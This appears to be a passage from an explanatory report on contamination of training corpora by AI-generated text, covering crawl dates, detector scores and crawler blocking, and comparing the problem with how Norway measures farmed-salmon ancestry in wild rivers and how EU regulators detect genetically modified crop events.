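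Anyone can copy old text without using it up, which is an advantage over old steel. But fallout declined after countries stopped testing nuclear bombs above ground, and most new steel is now clean enough, while the synthetic share of the web is still rising. Old text also goes out of date, unlike old steel, which works as well as new.

Common Crawl, the largest archive suited to this use, records when it captured each page. If a 2019 crawl contains the plumbing firm's advice on frozen pipes, that wording existed in 2019 and no chatbot wrote it. A date printed on the page is much weaker evidence, because the firm could have a chatbot rewrite the page in 2026 and leave "Posted in March 2019" at the top, or put an old date on a new page.

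A strict cut-off date also excludes some older human-written pages, because a crawler may first reach a page years after someone wrote it. A corpus builder can recover some text from newer crawls by checking whether the same wording appears in an older crawl.

Companies were already selling copywriting tools based on GPT-3 in 2021, so text from just before ChatGPT's release is not entirely human-written. But an earlier cutoff date would help little, because the synthetic share that Visokay and colleagues estimated rose by only 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023. Developers who train models on new text still need old crawls to set a detector's threshold, much as biologists use archived fish scales as a baseline for wild salmon.

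### What a cut-off costs

A model trained only on text from before 2023 has to work with questions and documents from later years. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured the effect of such gaps by training small models on single years of web text. They used three public corpora: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), the part of FineWeb that scores highest for educational value; Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024); and DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022). For each year of each corpus, they trained a 411-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens, then tested it on text from every other year.

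Some years are harder to predict than others, so they compared each model with one trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the average error of a model trained on text from year s when it predicts text from year t. If a model trained on 2016 text has an error of 3.2 on 2024 text, and one trained on 2024 text has an error of 3.0, the excess loss is 0.2.

In all three corpora, excess loss grew smoothly as the gap between the training and test years widened. It grew faster when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer. A date cut-off always puts a model in the worse position, with training text older than the text it must handle, and the gap widens every year the cut-off stays in place.

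Synthetic text cannot be the main cause, because DCLM-Baseline shows the same pattern and its data ends in 2022. But for test years after 2022, some of the excess may come from a model predicting chatbot prose poorly. A builder trying to avoid such prose would not count that as a loss. Changes in crawling also explain part of the drift. Common Crawl began to cover many more sites in 2017, and the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb and tripled in DCLM.

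Thomas and colleagues also compared models trained on all FineWeb text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. The five-year models usually predicted the following year's web pages and PubMed (biomedical) text better, but neither approach had a clear advantage on papers from the research repository arXiv. The team suggests keeping old text but sampling it less often as it ages, which is nearly the opposite of training only on text from before a fixed cut-off date.

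One compromise is to train mostly on old text and finish with a small amount of newer text that someone has checked. When the team gave their trained models a further 1.6 million tokens from a single year, text from the latest year worked best in every case for PubMed and in 12 of 18 cases for arXiv. The models were small, and prediction error is weak evidence of how well a large model would answer questions about recent events.

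Developers can also rely on web search for recent facts, but then the model reads the contaminated web while answering. *RAG Collapse* (2026) ran a detector on pages that ChatGPT had cited and classified 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

### Detector scores in released corpora

Corpus builders who set no cut-off date have been letting synthetic text in. Thomas and colleagues ran an open detector from Desklib on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC and averaged its scores by year. The averages were flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards, as did the frequency of four phrases typical of chatbots. They excluded the text that Nvidia deliberately generated for Nemotron-CC, so that text does not explain the rise in that corpus.

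Both corpora had already passed through strict quality filters. The average educational score of the FineWeb text hardly changed from year to year, so it did not reveal any difference. An average detector score cannot be converted into the share of synthetic text, and human writing also changed over those years. But an abrupt change in detector scores at the end of 2022, in two corpora with different filters, is hard to explain without synthetic text.

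### How clean trusted sources are

Official and academic sites look like a good place to find newer human text. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 5.8% of .gov pages and 6.1% of .edu pages were synthetic in August 2026, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. Their estimates for December 2021 were 1.8% and 1.2%, which is probably detector error, so the true 2026 levels may be nearer 4% and 5%. A batch of new web pages that was 35% synthetic would be about as clean after filtering by a detector that catches 90% of synthetic pages. Running the same detector on the .edu pages would reduce their synthetic share to less than 1%. However, the supply is small, since .com pages outnumbered .edu and .gov pages combined by about 18 to 1 in Pew's 2026 sample.

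Evidence on Wikipedia comes mainly from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students write articles as coursework. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the Pangram detector flagged 178 (5.8%) of the 3,078 articles created through the nonprofit's programmes since 2022. The flagged share of all student contributions peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Most of those flags are on drafts and exercises, and staff remove flagged text from live articles. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged nothing from before late 2022, so false positives are probably rare here.

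Students on a supervised course are not typical editors, and other editors also add synthetic text. Some of the flags on the students' work came from AI text already in the articles they were editing. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates the effect of language models at only about 1% in certain categories, but detectors may be missing a lot. *WETBench* (2025) tested eight detectors on the kinds of editing people do on Wikipedia, and all the main types of detector struggled.

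In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned editors from adding chatbot text, though it still allows AI-assisted translation and light copyediting. Such a ban does not stop editors from citing chatbot text, so an article written by a person can still repeat a chatbot's mistake. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references and footnotes pointing to French-language news sites that the technology outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated.

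Wikipedia allows an unusually precise date cut-off because it stores every past version of each article with the time of the edit. A corpus builder can take the last version from before ChatGPT's release and decide separately which later edits to accept. Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow also record when users post or edit answers. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers within days of the chatbot's release, but the ban doesn't show how many still get through, so its older answers are safer.

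*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found signs of a language model's involvement in around 10% of scientific papers published in 2024. The rate depends heavily on the field. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites 2024 estimates of 17.5% for computer science papers on arXiv and 5% for mathematics.

Mathematical writing has since changed quickly. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents detectors trained on proofs and other technical prose. One of them flagged 17.6% of the proofs sampled from arXiv papers in August 2026, but only 0.008% of proofs from three years before ChatGPT. The 17.6% only approximates the share of AI-written proofs, because the detector misses some of them and may flag proofs that a model only polished.

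A corpus builder using a general-purpose detector could miss most AI-written proofs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Binoculars caught 0.6% of proofs written by leading models. Pangram 4, using its own labels, caught 36%. A trusted source can therefore look cleaner than it is if the detector works poorly on that source's genre.

News varies more by publisher. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran Pangram on articles from summer 2025 and found that 9.1% were partly or wholly AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues note that most of the AI use was in small local outlets. Only 4% of articles in a hand-checked sample disclosed AI use, so a corpus builder would have to choose newspapers one by one instead of looking for labels.

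### Human text that crawlers can no longer collect

The publishers a corpus builder would choose often refuse to be crawled. They do so in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages named crawlers should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, but the crawlers of Common Crawl and the large AI companies have generally respected the file. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected these files from the million most visited websites. In September 2025, 9.5% of the sites blocked Common Crawl and 10.6% blocked GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

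For news, they matched 3,668 outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

| Rating for factual reporting | Outlets that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High | 55.4% |
| Mixed | 8.4% |
| Low | 3.7% |

The share of FineWeb's tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the first release of 2020 to 0.26% in a 2025 release. Blocking probably contributed, but the comparison cannot separate it from other changes in the crawls.

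When publishers block crawlers, the synthetic share of the crawled text can rise even if the number of synthetic pages stays the same. Suppose 350 of 1,000 new pages are synthetic and the owners of a fifth of the human pages block crawlers. The crawler then collects 350 synthetic pages and 520 human ones, so the synthetic share rises from 35% to about 40%. This assumes that content farms don't block crawlers, which seems likely given how few low-rated outlets block GPTBot.

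Old crawls become more valuable as websites block new ones. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Corpus builders can still find that text in the archive, though its publishers may also object to the use of archived copies.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in educational quality. The share of FineWeb that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But the classifier that assigns these scores was trained on a language model's ratings, so the increase may only reflect high scores for tidy chatbot explanations.

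The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other publishers block most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Developers who can pay are therefore gaining easier access to recent, professionally edited writing, while public corpora are losing it.

### Corpora built from documented sources

Other builders start from collections whose origin and licence they know. The largest open example is Common Corpus, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) assembled from government records, library collections, scientific papers, program code and openly licensed web text. It overlaps very little with web corpora. The team found that fewer than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb were also in Common Corpus.

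| Corpus | Main content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | Public-domain text and open-source code | 228 billion |
| Common Pile | Openly licensed English text | 1 trillion |
| KL3M | Administrative text, mostly from the US government | 1.2 trillion |
| Common Corpus | Public-domain and openly licensed text in many languages | 2 trillion |
| Training data of recent large models | Mostly web text | 14 to 36 trillion |

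Even if the four corpora didn't overlap, they would total about 4.4 trillion tokens, less than a third of the low end for recent models' training sets. A developer using only Common Corpus would have to repeat it 7 to 18 times to match those training sets, and a model learns less from each repetition. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on it that performed about as well as others of their size. This is encouraging for specialised models, but neither model was trained at the scale where the shortage matters.

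Documenting a source also does not establish who wrote the text. The financial reports in Common Corpus run to 2024, and a company can draft a report with a chatbot and file it with the regulator, so corpus builders need a date as well as a licence. Common Corpus records a creation year for its library material, which makes a cut-off date easy to apply there.

Scanned books offer the strongest evidence of human authorship, because a corpus builder can trace the text to a physical copy. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* describes a Harvard-led release of such scans, with the largest concentration from the 19th century. The age of these books is a drawback. Thomas and colleagues measured gaps of at most 12 years, and a gap of 150 years would presumably do far more harm. Scanning software also makes errors with old print.

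Developers can commission recent text when they need to be sure a person wrote it. At 10 cents a word, a trillion tokens would cost about $75 billion, so nobody will build a pre-training corpus this way. The 1.6 million tokens that Thomas and colleagues used to update their models would cost about $120,000, plus the cost of logging the writing process.

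## How fisheries regulators measure farmed ancestry in wild salmon

Fisheries biologists have spent decades on a problem much like keeping AI-generated text out of training corpora. Farmed Atlantic salmon escape from net pens, breed with wild salmon and leave offspring that look wild. Biologists call the lasting entry of genes from one population into another introgression. The best-documented case is in Norway, where farms hold about 450 million salmon, roughly 1,000 for every wild one (Hagen, Hindar and colleagues, 2025, *Genetic Markers for Tracing Introgression of Farmed Atlantic Salmon*).

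### How farmed genes spread through a river

Norwegian breeders started with wild salmon and have selected for traits such as fast growth over about 14 generations. In *Identifying escaped farmed salmon from fish scales using deep learning*, Willmes, Aamodt and colleagues (2025) estimate that 200,000 to 300,000 fish escape each year because of equipment failures, human error and storms. Most of these fish die at sea, but some swim up rivers and spawn.

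Escaped farmed salmon are poor breeders. Glover, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Consequences of Domestication‐Introgression in Wild Populations Using Genetic Markers*, simulated a salmon river, assuming that an escaped female has 30% of a wild female's spawning success and an escaped male only 5% of a wild male's. At those rates, if five escapees of each sex join 45 wild fish of each sex, the escaped females contribute about 3.2% of the maternal genes and the escaped males about 0.6% of the paternal genes. The escapees therefore make up 10% of the spawners but contribute only about 1.9% of the next generation's genes.

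Each cross with a wild fish halves the farmed share in a line of descent. A first-generation hybrid has 50% farmed ancestry, its offspring with a wild fish 25%, and the next two generations about 12.5% and 6%. The river's average does not halve this way, because crossing only spreads the farmed genes over more fish. In the simulation, an escapee share of 10% each year raised average farmed ancestry to 4.1% after 25 years and 6.7% after 50. After 50 more years without escapes, the average had fallen only to 6.2%. Biologists therefore have to measure small amounts of farmed ancestry in many fish, most of which have no recent farmed ancestor.

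### Markers that differ only in frequency

Norway measures farmed ancestry with a set of diagnostic markers because no single gene separates farmed salmon from wild ones. Each marker is a site in the DNA where one variant is more common in farmed fish than in wild fish. Researchers chose the first set in 2011 by comparing 4,514 sites between three major farmed lines and old samples from 13 wild populations. Routine monitoring has used 48 of these markers.

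Suppose one variant of each marker makes up 60% of the copies in farmed fish and 40% in wild fish. A salmon has two copies of each of the 48 markers, or 96 in all. Farmed fish would have about 58 copies of the farm-typical variants on average and wild fish about 38, with a standard deviation of about 5 in both groups, so the two groups would seldom overlap. A hybrid would have about 48 copies, but so might an unusual farmed or wild fish. A fish with 25% farmed ancestry would have about 43, well within the normal range for wild fish.

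Averaging over many fish makes up for much of this. In a sample of 100, the average number of copies has a standard deviation of about 0.5. A river with 5% farmed ancestry would average about 39.4 copies, two standard deviations above an unaffected river, even though nobody could tell which of its fish had farmed ancestors.

### From old scales to a river's average

Biologists use old scales to learn what wild salmon were like genetically before farming. Researchers have collected salmon scales since the early 1900s to study growth, and dried scales still contain DNA. *A standardized method for quantifying unidirectional genetic introgression* (Karlsson, Diserud and colleagues, 2014) used historical samples from 20 wild populations as a baseline and compared them with samples from the main breeding lines.

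Wild salmon differ between rivers, and farmed salmon differ between lines, so the team simulated one typical population of each kind. For the wild "centre point", they took an equal number of fish from every wild population, simulated random mating among them and kept 100 offspring. They made the farmed centre point in the same way. A program called STRUCTURE then compares one real fish at a time with these 200 simulated fish and estimates P(wild), the probability that it belongs with the wild group. Each fish is tested separately because the program's estimates depend on how many fish of each kind it analyses together.

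Even purely wild fish do not score exactly 1. The historical wild samples averaged 0.93 and the farmed ones 0.07, so the method rescales a river's average:

wild share = (river average − farmed average) / (wild average − farmed average)

This has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen correction for detector errors. A river whose salmon average 0.85 has a wild share of 0.78 / 0.86, or about 91%, and introgression of about 9%.

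Karlsson and colleagues tested the method on 1,300 simulated first-generation hybrids. Individual scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, and only 27% fell between the usual ranges for farmed and wild fish. But the average was 0.48, which gives a wild share of 47.7%, close to the correct 50%. In a second test, they used real offspring of farmed and wild parents to represent a river after two generations with 20% escapees. The expected wild share was 89%, and the estimate was 87%. The estimate could vary from 79 to 93% with a sample of 100 fish, and from 74 to 97% with 30.

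If a river has no old samples, regulators can use the general wild average as its baseline, but the estimate is less precise. The historical populations had averages between 0.88 and 0.98. If a river now averages 0.90, the general baseline gives an introgression of about 3.5%. The true figure would be nearly 9% if the river started at 0.98, and zero if it started at 0.88.

Some baselines may also already contain farmed genes, which would make later introgression look smaller than it is. In *Atlantic salmon populations invaded by farmed escapees*, Glover, Pertoldi and colleagues (2013) compared old and recent samples from 20 rivers. Several of the old samples date from the early 1970s, but most are from the late 1980s or early 1990s, when farming was well under way. The team removed fish whose scales showed growth on a farm, but this would miss hybrids born in the river.

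### How Norway classifies its rivers

Norway adopted a quality norm for wild salmon in 2013. The Norwegian Institute for Nature Research and the Institute of Marine Research assign each population to one of four classes of "genetic integrity". Diserud, Hindar and colleagues (2015) set out the criteria in *Genetisk påvirkning av rømt oppdrettslaks på ville laksebestander* ("Genetic impact of escaped farmed salmon on wild salmon populations"). Diserud, Hindar and colleagues (2023) published an update under the same title that covers 250 populations.

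| Class | Main criterion | Populations in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No test indicates genetic change | 82 (32.8%) |
| Yellow | Weak signs, such as a borderline test or an estimate of 4% or less | 70 (28.0%) |
| Orange | Statistically significant introgression between 4 and 10% | 21 (8.4%) |
| Red | Statistically significant introgression of 10% or more | 77 (30.8%) |

News reports often give one of two figures from this table. "Two-thirds of populations" includes the yellow, orange and red classes, so it counts 70 rivers where the evidence is weak. The "31%" in Science Norway's *Significant genetic changes in wild salmon* covers only the red class. "Significant" in that title means large, since the changes in the orange rivers were also statistically significant.

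*Widespread genetic introgression of escaped farmed Atlantic salmon in wild salmon populations* (Karlsson, Diserud and colleagues, 2016) is the best source for an average, which the classes do not give. It estimated a mean introgression of 6.4% across 109 rivers with at least 20 adult fish each. The median was 2.3% and the highest value 42.2%, so a minority of badly affected rivers pulled the mean up.

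A population can be classified from as few as 20 fish, and the worst sample from the latest salmon generation, about six years, normally determines its class. In the river Lærdalselva, a 2006 sample had no significant introgression, one from 2007 had 6.8% and one from 2014 had 16.2%. The river entered the red class in 2015, although the 2014 sample contained only 21 fish. It must have left that class by 2020, because the 2023 update moved it to a worse class again. In that update, 18 populations moved to a worse class and 16 to a better one, partly because researchers added new samples or dropped old ones.

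The share of populations rated red rose from 25% of 125 in 2015 to 31% in 2023, but this does not establish that rivers got worse. The number of populations assessed doubled in between, and seven of the 12 added since 2020 were red.

### What regulators do with the figures

The quality norm has two parts. One rates genetic integrity, and the other rates whether enough fish spawn and whether the river has a normal surplus to catch. The worse rating decides the river's overall class, according to an annex published on Regjeringen, the Norwegian government's website. A river with plenty of fish can therefore still rate "very poor" because of farmed ancestry.

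Genetic samples record past breeding, so regulators also count the escapees currently in rivers. SalmonBusiness' *Norway* reports that researchers surveyed 215 rivers in 2025, the most since the programme began in 2014. Most rivers had few escapees. Those in Troms county had more, probably because 27,000 salmon escaped from a farm shortly before wild fish began entering the rivers.

Trained readers can identify most escaped farmed salmon by their scales. Farmed fish grow steadily on regular feed, which leaves evenly spaced rings. Wild fish have narrow winter bands and an abrupt change where they left the river for the sea. Readers are correct about 90% of the time. Willmes and colleagues trained an image classifier on scale pictures and tested it on 13,426 others. It identified 96% of the fish that readers had labelled farmed, and 95% of its farmed labels matched the readers' labels.

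Most rivers have a much smaller share of escapees than the 8.7% in that test. The test results imply that the classifier flagged about 0.5% of wild fish. At that rate, a third of the flags would be wrong in a river with 1% escapees. The true error rate is probably lower, because some disagreements between the classifier and the human scale readers must be the readers' mistakes. Among 1,890 fish that genetic tests had rated as probably wild, the classifier flagged one. Fish that escape very young are harder for both people and software to identify, because they grow like wild salmon afterward. Neither can identify an escapee's offspring, which grow up in the river and have wild-type scales.

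Norway's Institute of Marine Research assesses the risk from escaped salmon each year, using river counts, official escape figures, the farmed ancestry already present in wild stocks and the strength of those stocks. In *Rømt oppdrettslaks* ("Escaped farmed salmon"), Solberg, Andersen and colleagues (2024) rated the risk of further genetic change as high in five of the country's 13 production areas, moderate in five and low in three. Where escapees are numerous, the farming industry's association must pay for or organise their removal, but crews usually arrive a year late, after the fish that triggered the response have spawned.

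Regulators can sometimes trace an escaped salmon to its farm. The Institute of Marine Research runs a forensic service that compares the escapee's DNA with samples from fish farms, and by 2013 it had profiled about 6,000 farmed fish. This works because breeding companies distribute their fish unevenly among farms, so neighbouring farms may hold genetically different stock.

### Replacing the markers

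Karlsson and colleagues warned in a 2014 paper that farmed salmon are "a moving target". The fish keep changing genetically as breeders select, small breeding populations drift, and companies introduce new lines. By 2025, three to five generations separated current farmed fish from the year-2000 fish on which the 48-marker panel was based. Farms were also increasingly using two other lines, Rauma and Stofnfiskur.

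Hagen and colleagues genotyped 721 farmed fish from all five current lines and 1,029 wild Norwegian fish at 57,545 markers. The old panel performed much worse on these fish than it had in 2014. One farmed fish in 20 scored above 0.84 for P(wild), whereas in 2014 one in 20 had scored above 0.33. The team attributes the decline mainly to the two added lines.

They then selected up to 250 new markers for each of Norway's two main groups of wild salmon, using only markers at which all five farmed lines differed from the wild group in the same direction. They measured the difference with FST, which is 0 when two groups have the same variants at the same frequencies and 1 when they share none.

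| Wild group | All 57,545 markers | Old panel of 48 | New panel of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Atlantic | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| Barents/White Sea | 0.051 | 0.132 | 0.322 |

All three columns describe the same recent fish, so the increase from 0.055 to 0.094 reflects better markers, not growing differences between farmed and wild salmon. An FST of 0.32 is roughly what a variant would show if its frequency were 72% in one group and 28% in the other. The East Atlantic group is harder to separate from farmed salmon because breeders took their founding fish from it.

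With the new panel, 95% of farmed fish scored below 0.22 and 95% of East Atlantic wild fish above 0.86. Simulated first-generation hybrids mostly fell between 0.26 and 0.74, so regulators can now recognise most of them individually. Fish with one farmed grandparent may still be hard to identify in the East Atlantic group. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team used the same fish to choose the markers and to test them. An opposite bias favours the old panel, which had helped select the wild fish.

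A new panel also needs a new baseline, made from scales collected before salmon farming began. Most of the older samples failed on the equipment used to read all 57,545 markers, though other methods can read a smaller set from degraded DNA. Many Icelandic rivers have no old samples at all. Hagen and colleagues suggest using modern fish there and removing any hybrids. That should work well in Iceland, where wild and farmed salmon differ greatly, but a fish with one distant farmed ancestor could stay in the baseline.

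### Ireland's first national survey

Irish researchers led by University College Cork applied similar methods to 6,322 young salmon sampled between 2023 and 2025. Fish Farming Expert's *Farmed salmon DNA found in wild fish* reports that they found introgression in 41 of the 123 river populations with enough fish to assess. That is a third of the populations, not a third of all fish. The team rated the impact low in 33 of the 41, moderate in seven and high in one.

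Introgression was more common near sea farms and near freshwater sites that rear young salmon. Some rivers on the north-east, east and south coasts also had raised levels, although they are far from any Irish farm. For 42 rivers, the researchers compared their results with samples from 2003 to 2008. Farmed ancestry had risen in eight, fallen in six and not changed significantly in 28. Biologists had already found farmed genes in Irish rivers in the 1990s, so the comparison measures change since the early 2000s, not the total effect of farming.

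### Marking fish before release

Hatcheries on the Pacific coast of North America have an easier task, because they release young salmon on purpose and can mark them first. The simplest mark is a clipped adipose fin, the small fleshy fin in front of the tail. Anyone can see that the fin is missing, and in many fisheries anglers may keep clipped fish but must release the others. A clip doesn't show which hatchery a fish came from, and some programmes release fish unclipped to protect them from anglers.

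A coded wire tag carries more information. Staff inject a steel wire about a millimetre long into the fish's snout. A number on the wire identifies the hatchery and release group. A metal detector finds the tag, but someone normally has to cut it out of a dead fish to read it.

In parentage-based tagging, a hatchery genotypes the adults it breeds so that a laboratory can later match a fish to its parents without a physical mark. If the hatchery genotypes 95% of its adults, about 90% of the offspring have two genotyped parents. Researchers used the same principle in the Norwegian river Guddalselva, where managers planted about 75,000 eggs from genotyped parents in 2016. The researchers later identified about 750 of the resulting young fish and excluded them from their study.

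Marks let managers limit hatchery fish on the spawning grounds. The Hatchery Scientific Review Group, a US expert panel, recommended limits for the most important wild populations. If the hatchery breeds a separate line, its fish should make up less than 5% of spawners. If the hatchery regularly brings in wild parents, the limit is 30%, and the wild share of its breeding stock should be at least twice the hatchery share of spawners in the river. For example, if 30% of spawners in the river came from the hatchery, at least 60% of the hatchery's breeding stock would need to be wild.

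Salmon don't inherit fin clips or wire tags. The offspring of two clipped fish hatch in the river with intact fins, so biologists count them as wild in surveys. Marking every farmed salmon in Norway would make escapees easier to remove, but biologists would still need genetic markers to measure introgression.

Hatcheries can also spread farmed genes if they breed from fish that only look wild. In *Supplementary stocking selects for domesticated genotypes*, Hagen, Jensen and colleagues (2019) compared adult salmon caught over three decades in Norway's River Eira. Farmed ancestry averaged 27% in hatchery-reared fish and 9.2% in fish born in the river. Parents with farmed ancestry had apparently left more offspring in the hatchery than other parents. Norway now tests breeding fish and rejects those with detectable farmed ancestry.

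### How much harm farmed ancestry does

Most field evidence indicates that farmed genes reduce survival in the wild. Wacker, Aronsen and colleagues (2021), in *Selection against individuals from genetic introgression of escaped farmed salmon*, followed two year groups of young salmon in the River Alta from their first summer to the age of two. Average farmed ancestry fell from 5.0% to 1.8% in the first group and from 9.5% to 5.9% in the second. Fish classed as having farmed ancestry survived 70% less often than wild fish in the first group and 49% less often in the second. The samples were small for such low levels of farmed ancestry, and one of the two main tests narrowly missed statistical significance.

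Such deaths reduce farmed ancestry, but they may also leave a river with fewer salmon. In the 2025 simulation by Glover and colleagues, 50 years with 10% escapees cut the number of returning adults by about 9%, and 25% escapees cut it by about 20%. The team thinks the model may overstate the decline, because studies disagree about whether fish with farmed ancestry survive less well at sea.

The simulation also raises doubts about what the markers measure after escapes stop. In the 10% scenario, farmed ancestry measured at markers closely tied to survival fell from 4.8% to 1.9% during the 50-year recovery, while true farmed ancestry hardly changed. Natural selection had removed many of the harmful variants and left the harmless ones. Norway's markers probably behave more like the harmless ones, and Hagen and colleagues excluded sites under strong selection from the new panel. A red rating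 may therefore describe a river's history better than its present condition. Glover and colleagues conclude that effects are small below 10% introgression, so they regard the current limits as highly protective.

The river Guddalselva provides the strongest case for distinguishing farmed ancestry from harm. *Domestication‐Admixed Atlantic Salmon (Salmo salar) Establish a Productive Population in the Wild* (Harvey, Skaala and colleagues, 2026) describes how salmon from neighbouring rivers colonised it after researchers began letting wild-looking fish through a trap in 2011. The 291 spawners that arrived by 2016 had 37% farmed ancestry on average, nearly four times the threshold for the red class.

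The team used DNA to match young fish leaving for the sea with their parents. Spawners with more farmed ancestry were not significantly less likely to have offspring among these young fish, and did not have significantly fewer offspring among them. The river produced about four young salmon per 100 square metres a year, within the range of two to seven in four comparable rivers. About 1.4% returned from the sea, towards the low end for wild populations.

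Harvey and colleagues did not compare these fish with purely wild salmon, and the newcomers had no established wild population to compete with. Most also descended from fish that had survived several generations of natural selection in other rivers. According to SalmonBusiness' *Wild salmon*, fish with more farmed ancestry had somewhat fewer offspring, though the difference was not significant. Harvey cautioned that the result concerns one recently established population and is not evidence that escapees leave wild stocks unharmed.

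The findings from Alta and Guddalselva can both be right. Alta's wild salmon belong to the Barents/White Sea group, which is genetically further from farmed fish and has adapted to long northern winters. Guddalselva is in western Norway, where many of the farmed lines originated, so farmed genes may be less of a handicap there. If so, the same 10% threshold corresponds to different amounts of harm in different rivers.

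## How crop regulators trace engineered genes and police seed purity

Salmon biologists estimate farmed ancestry from genetic markers that differ only in frequency between farmed and wild fish. Crop regulators usually have a clearer target, because most genetically modified (GM) crops carry a stretch of DNA that no conventional plant of the same species has. A laboratory that finds this DNA in a seed knows the seed is engineered. But it can find the DNA only if its sample includes an engineered seed and it knows which DNA to look for. Some newer engineered plants also contain no foreign DNA.

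### How engineered seed gets into other crops

Wind carries maize pollen. Most of it lands within a few tens of metres, but some travels much further, and each grain from an engineered plant that fertilises a neighbour's cob can produce a kernel carrying the engineered gene. Rice and flax mostly pollinate themselves, so engineered and conventional seed are more likely to mix in machinery or storage than through pollen. An emptied combine harvester can still hold tens of kilograms of grain, and trucks and storage bins also carry seed from one load into the next.

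Seed that falls to the ground at harvest can sprout in later years as "volunteer" plants. D'Hertefeldt and colleagues reported in 2008 that engineered oilseed rape was still coming up at a Swedish trial site ten years after the trial, although staff had tried to remove it.

Contamination from a few engineered kernels in a cargo of maize for milling ends when people eat the flour. But if a farmer plants one of those kernels, pollen from the resulting plant can reach a wild relative of the crop or a landrace, a local variety that farmers maintain by saving their own seed. A plant with one copy of an inserted gene passes it to about half its offspring. Each cross dilutes the rest of the engineered plant's DNA, but the inserted gene stays whole in every descendant that inherits it. Unless the gene helps or harms the plants, only chance changes how common it is, so it can persist for many generations.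 Testing one shipment can reveal a stray presence, but researchers have to follow a population over time to establish introgression, the gene's lasting incorporation into that population.

### Testing for a single event

Older genetic engineering inserts DNA at a random place in a plant's genome. Regulators call each successful insertion an "event", and all the plant's descendants carry the same one. At each end of the insert, foreign DNA meets plant DNA in a sequence very unlikely to form again by chance. *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis* (2023), a report by the European Network of GMO Laboratories, explains how official laboratories use these junctions.

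A developer who wants EU approval must supply the sequence, a test for the event and reference material to calibrate the test. The EU's reference laboratory checks the test before approval, and by 2023 it had validated tests for 89 events.

The tests use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen piece of DNA. The laboratory grinds up a sample, extracts the DNA and adds two short primers. One primer matches the insert and the other matches the plant DNA beside it. An enzyme copies the stretch between them, which is typically 70 to 150 DNA letters long. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so twenty cycles produce about a million. In a conventional plant, the primer for the insert has nothing to attach to, so the doubling does not occur.

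To measure how much engineered material is present, the laboratory also copies a gene that every plant of the species has. Suppose the signal from this gene reaches a set level after 24 cycles and the signal from the event after 31. The event needed seven more doublings, so it started at about 1/128 of the gene's amount, or 0.8%. In practice, the laboratory calibrates the result against the reference material, because many engineered plants carry the insert on only one of their two copies of a chromosome.

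Testing every sample for every known event would be slow, so laboratories first screen for elements that many events share, such as the 35S promoter, a genetic switch taken from a plant virus. If the screen is positive, they test for individual events to find out which one is present.

An unregistered event can go undetected at both steps. No laboratory has primers for its junctions, and if its developer used unusual elements, the screen is negative too. Even if the screen detects the 35S promoter, the laboratory may attribute the signal to an approved event in the shipment and miss an unapproved one with the same promoter. Once a laboratory suspects an unapproved event, it can confirm the suspicion by finding DNA that no approved crop contains, without measuring the amount or identifying the exact event.

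### Thresholds and paper records

EU law sets different limits for approved and unapproved events:

| Material | Limit in the EU |
|---|---|
| Approved event in food or feed | No label needed up to 0.9% of an ingredient, if the presence is accidental or technically unavoidable |
| Unapproved event in food | Zero tolerance |
| Some unapproved events in feed | Tolerated below 0.1% by mass |

The feed exception covers events whose approval has expired or is still pending. For pending events, another country must already have approved the crop, the EU application must have been open for more than three months, and a validated test must exist. The European Food Safety Authority must also have found no harm at such low levels. The 0.9% exemption applies to food, feed and grain for direct processing, not to seed for planting.

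The 0.9% figure is a labelling threshold, not a safety limit. It determines only when a seller must tell buyers about an approved event, which the EU has already judged safe. A laboratory can enforce zero tolerance only down to the smallest amount its test can detect in the sample it received.

Regulators trace engineered crops through written records as well as laboratory tests. Each approved event has a unique identifier, such as MON-ØØ81Ø-6 for the insect-resistant maize MON810. Under EU law, anyone who sells a product containing the event to another business must pass on the identifier in writing, and both must keep the record for five years. EU law also requires a label on oil from engineered soybeans even when refining has left no testable DNA, and in those cases inspectors can enforce the rule only by checking records.

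### How many seeds to test

Suppose a share p of the seeds in a large, well-mixed lot is engineered. The chance that a random sample of n seeds contains none is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that figure must be 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Engineered share | Seeds needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 330 seeds include one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | About 330 | 95% |
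| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 28% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 3% |

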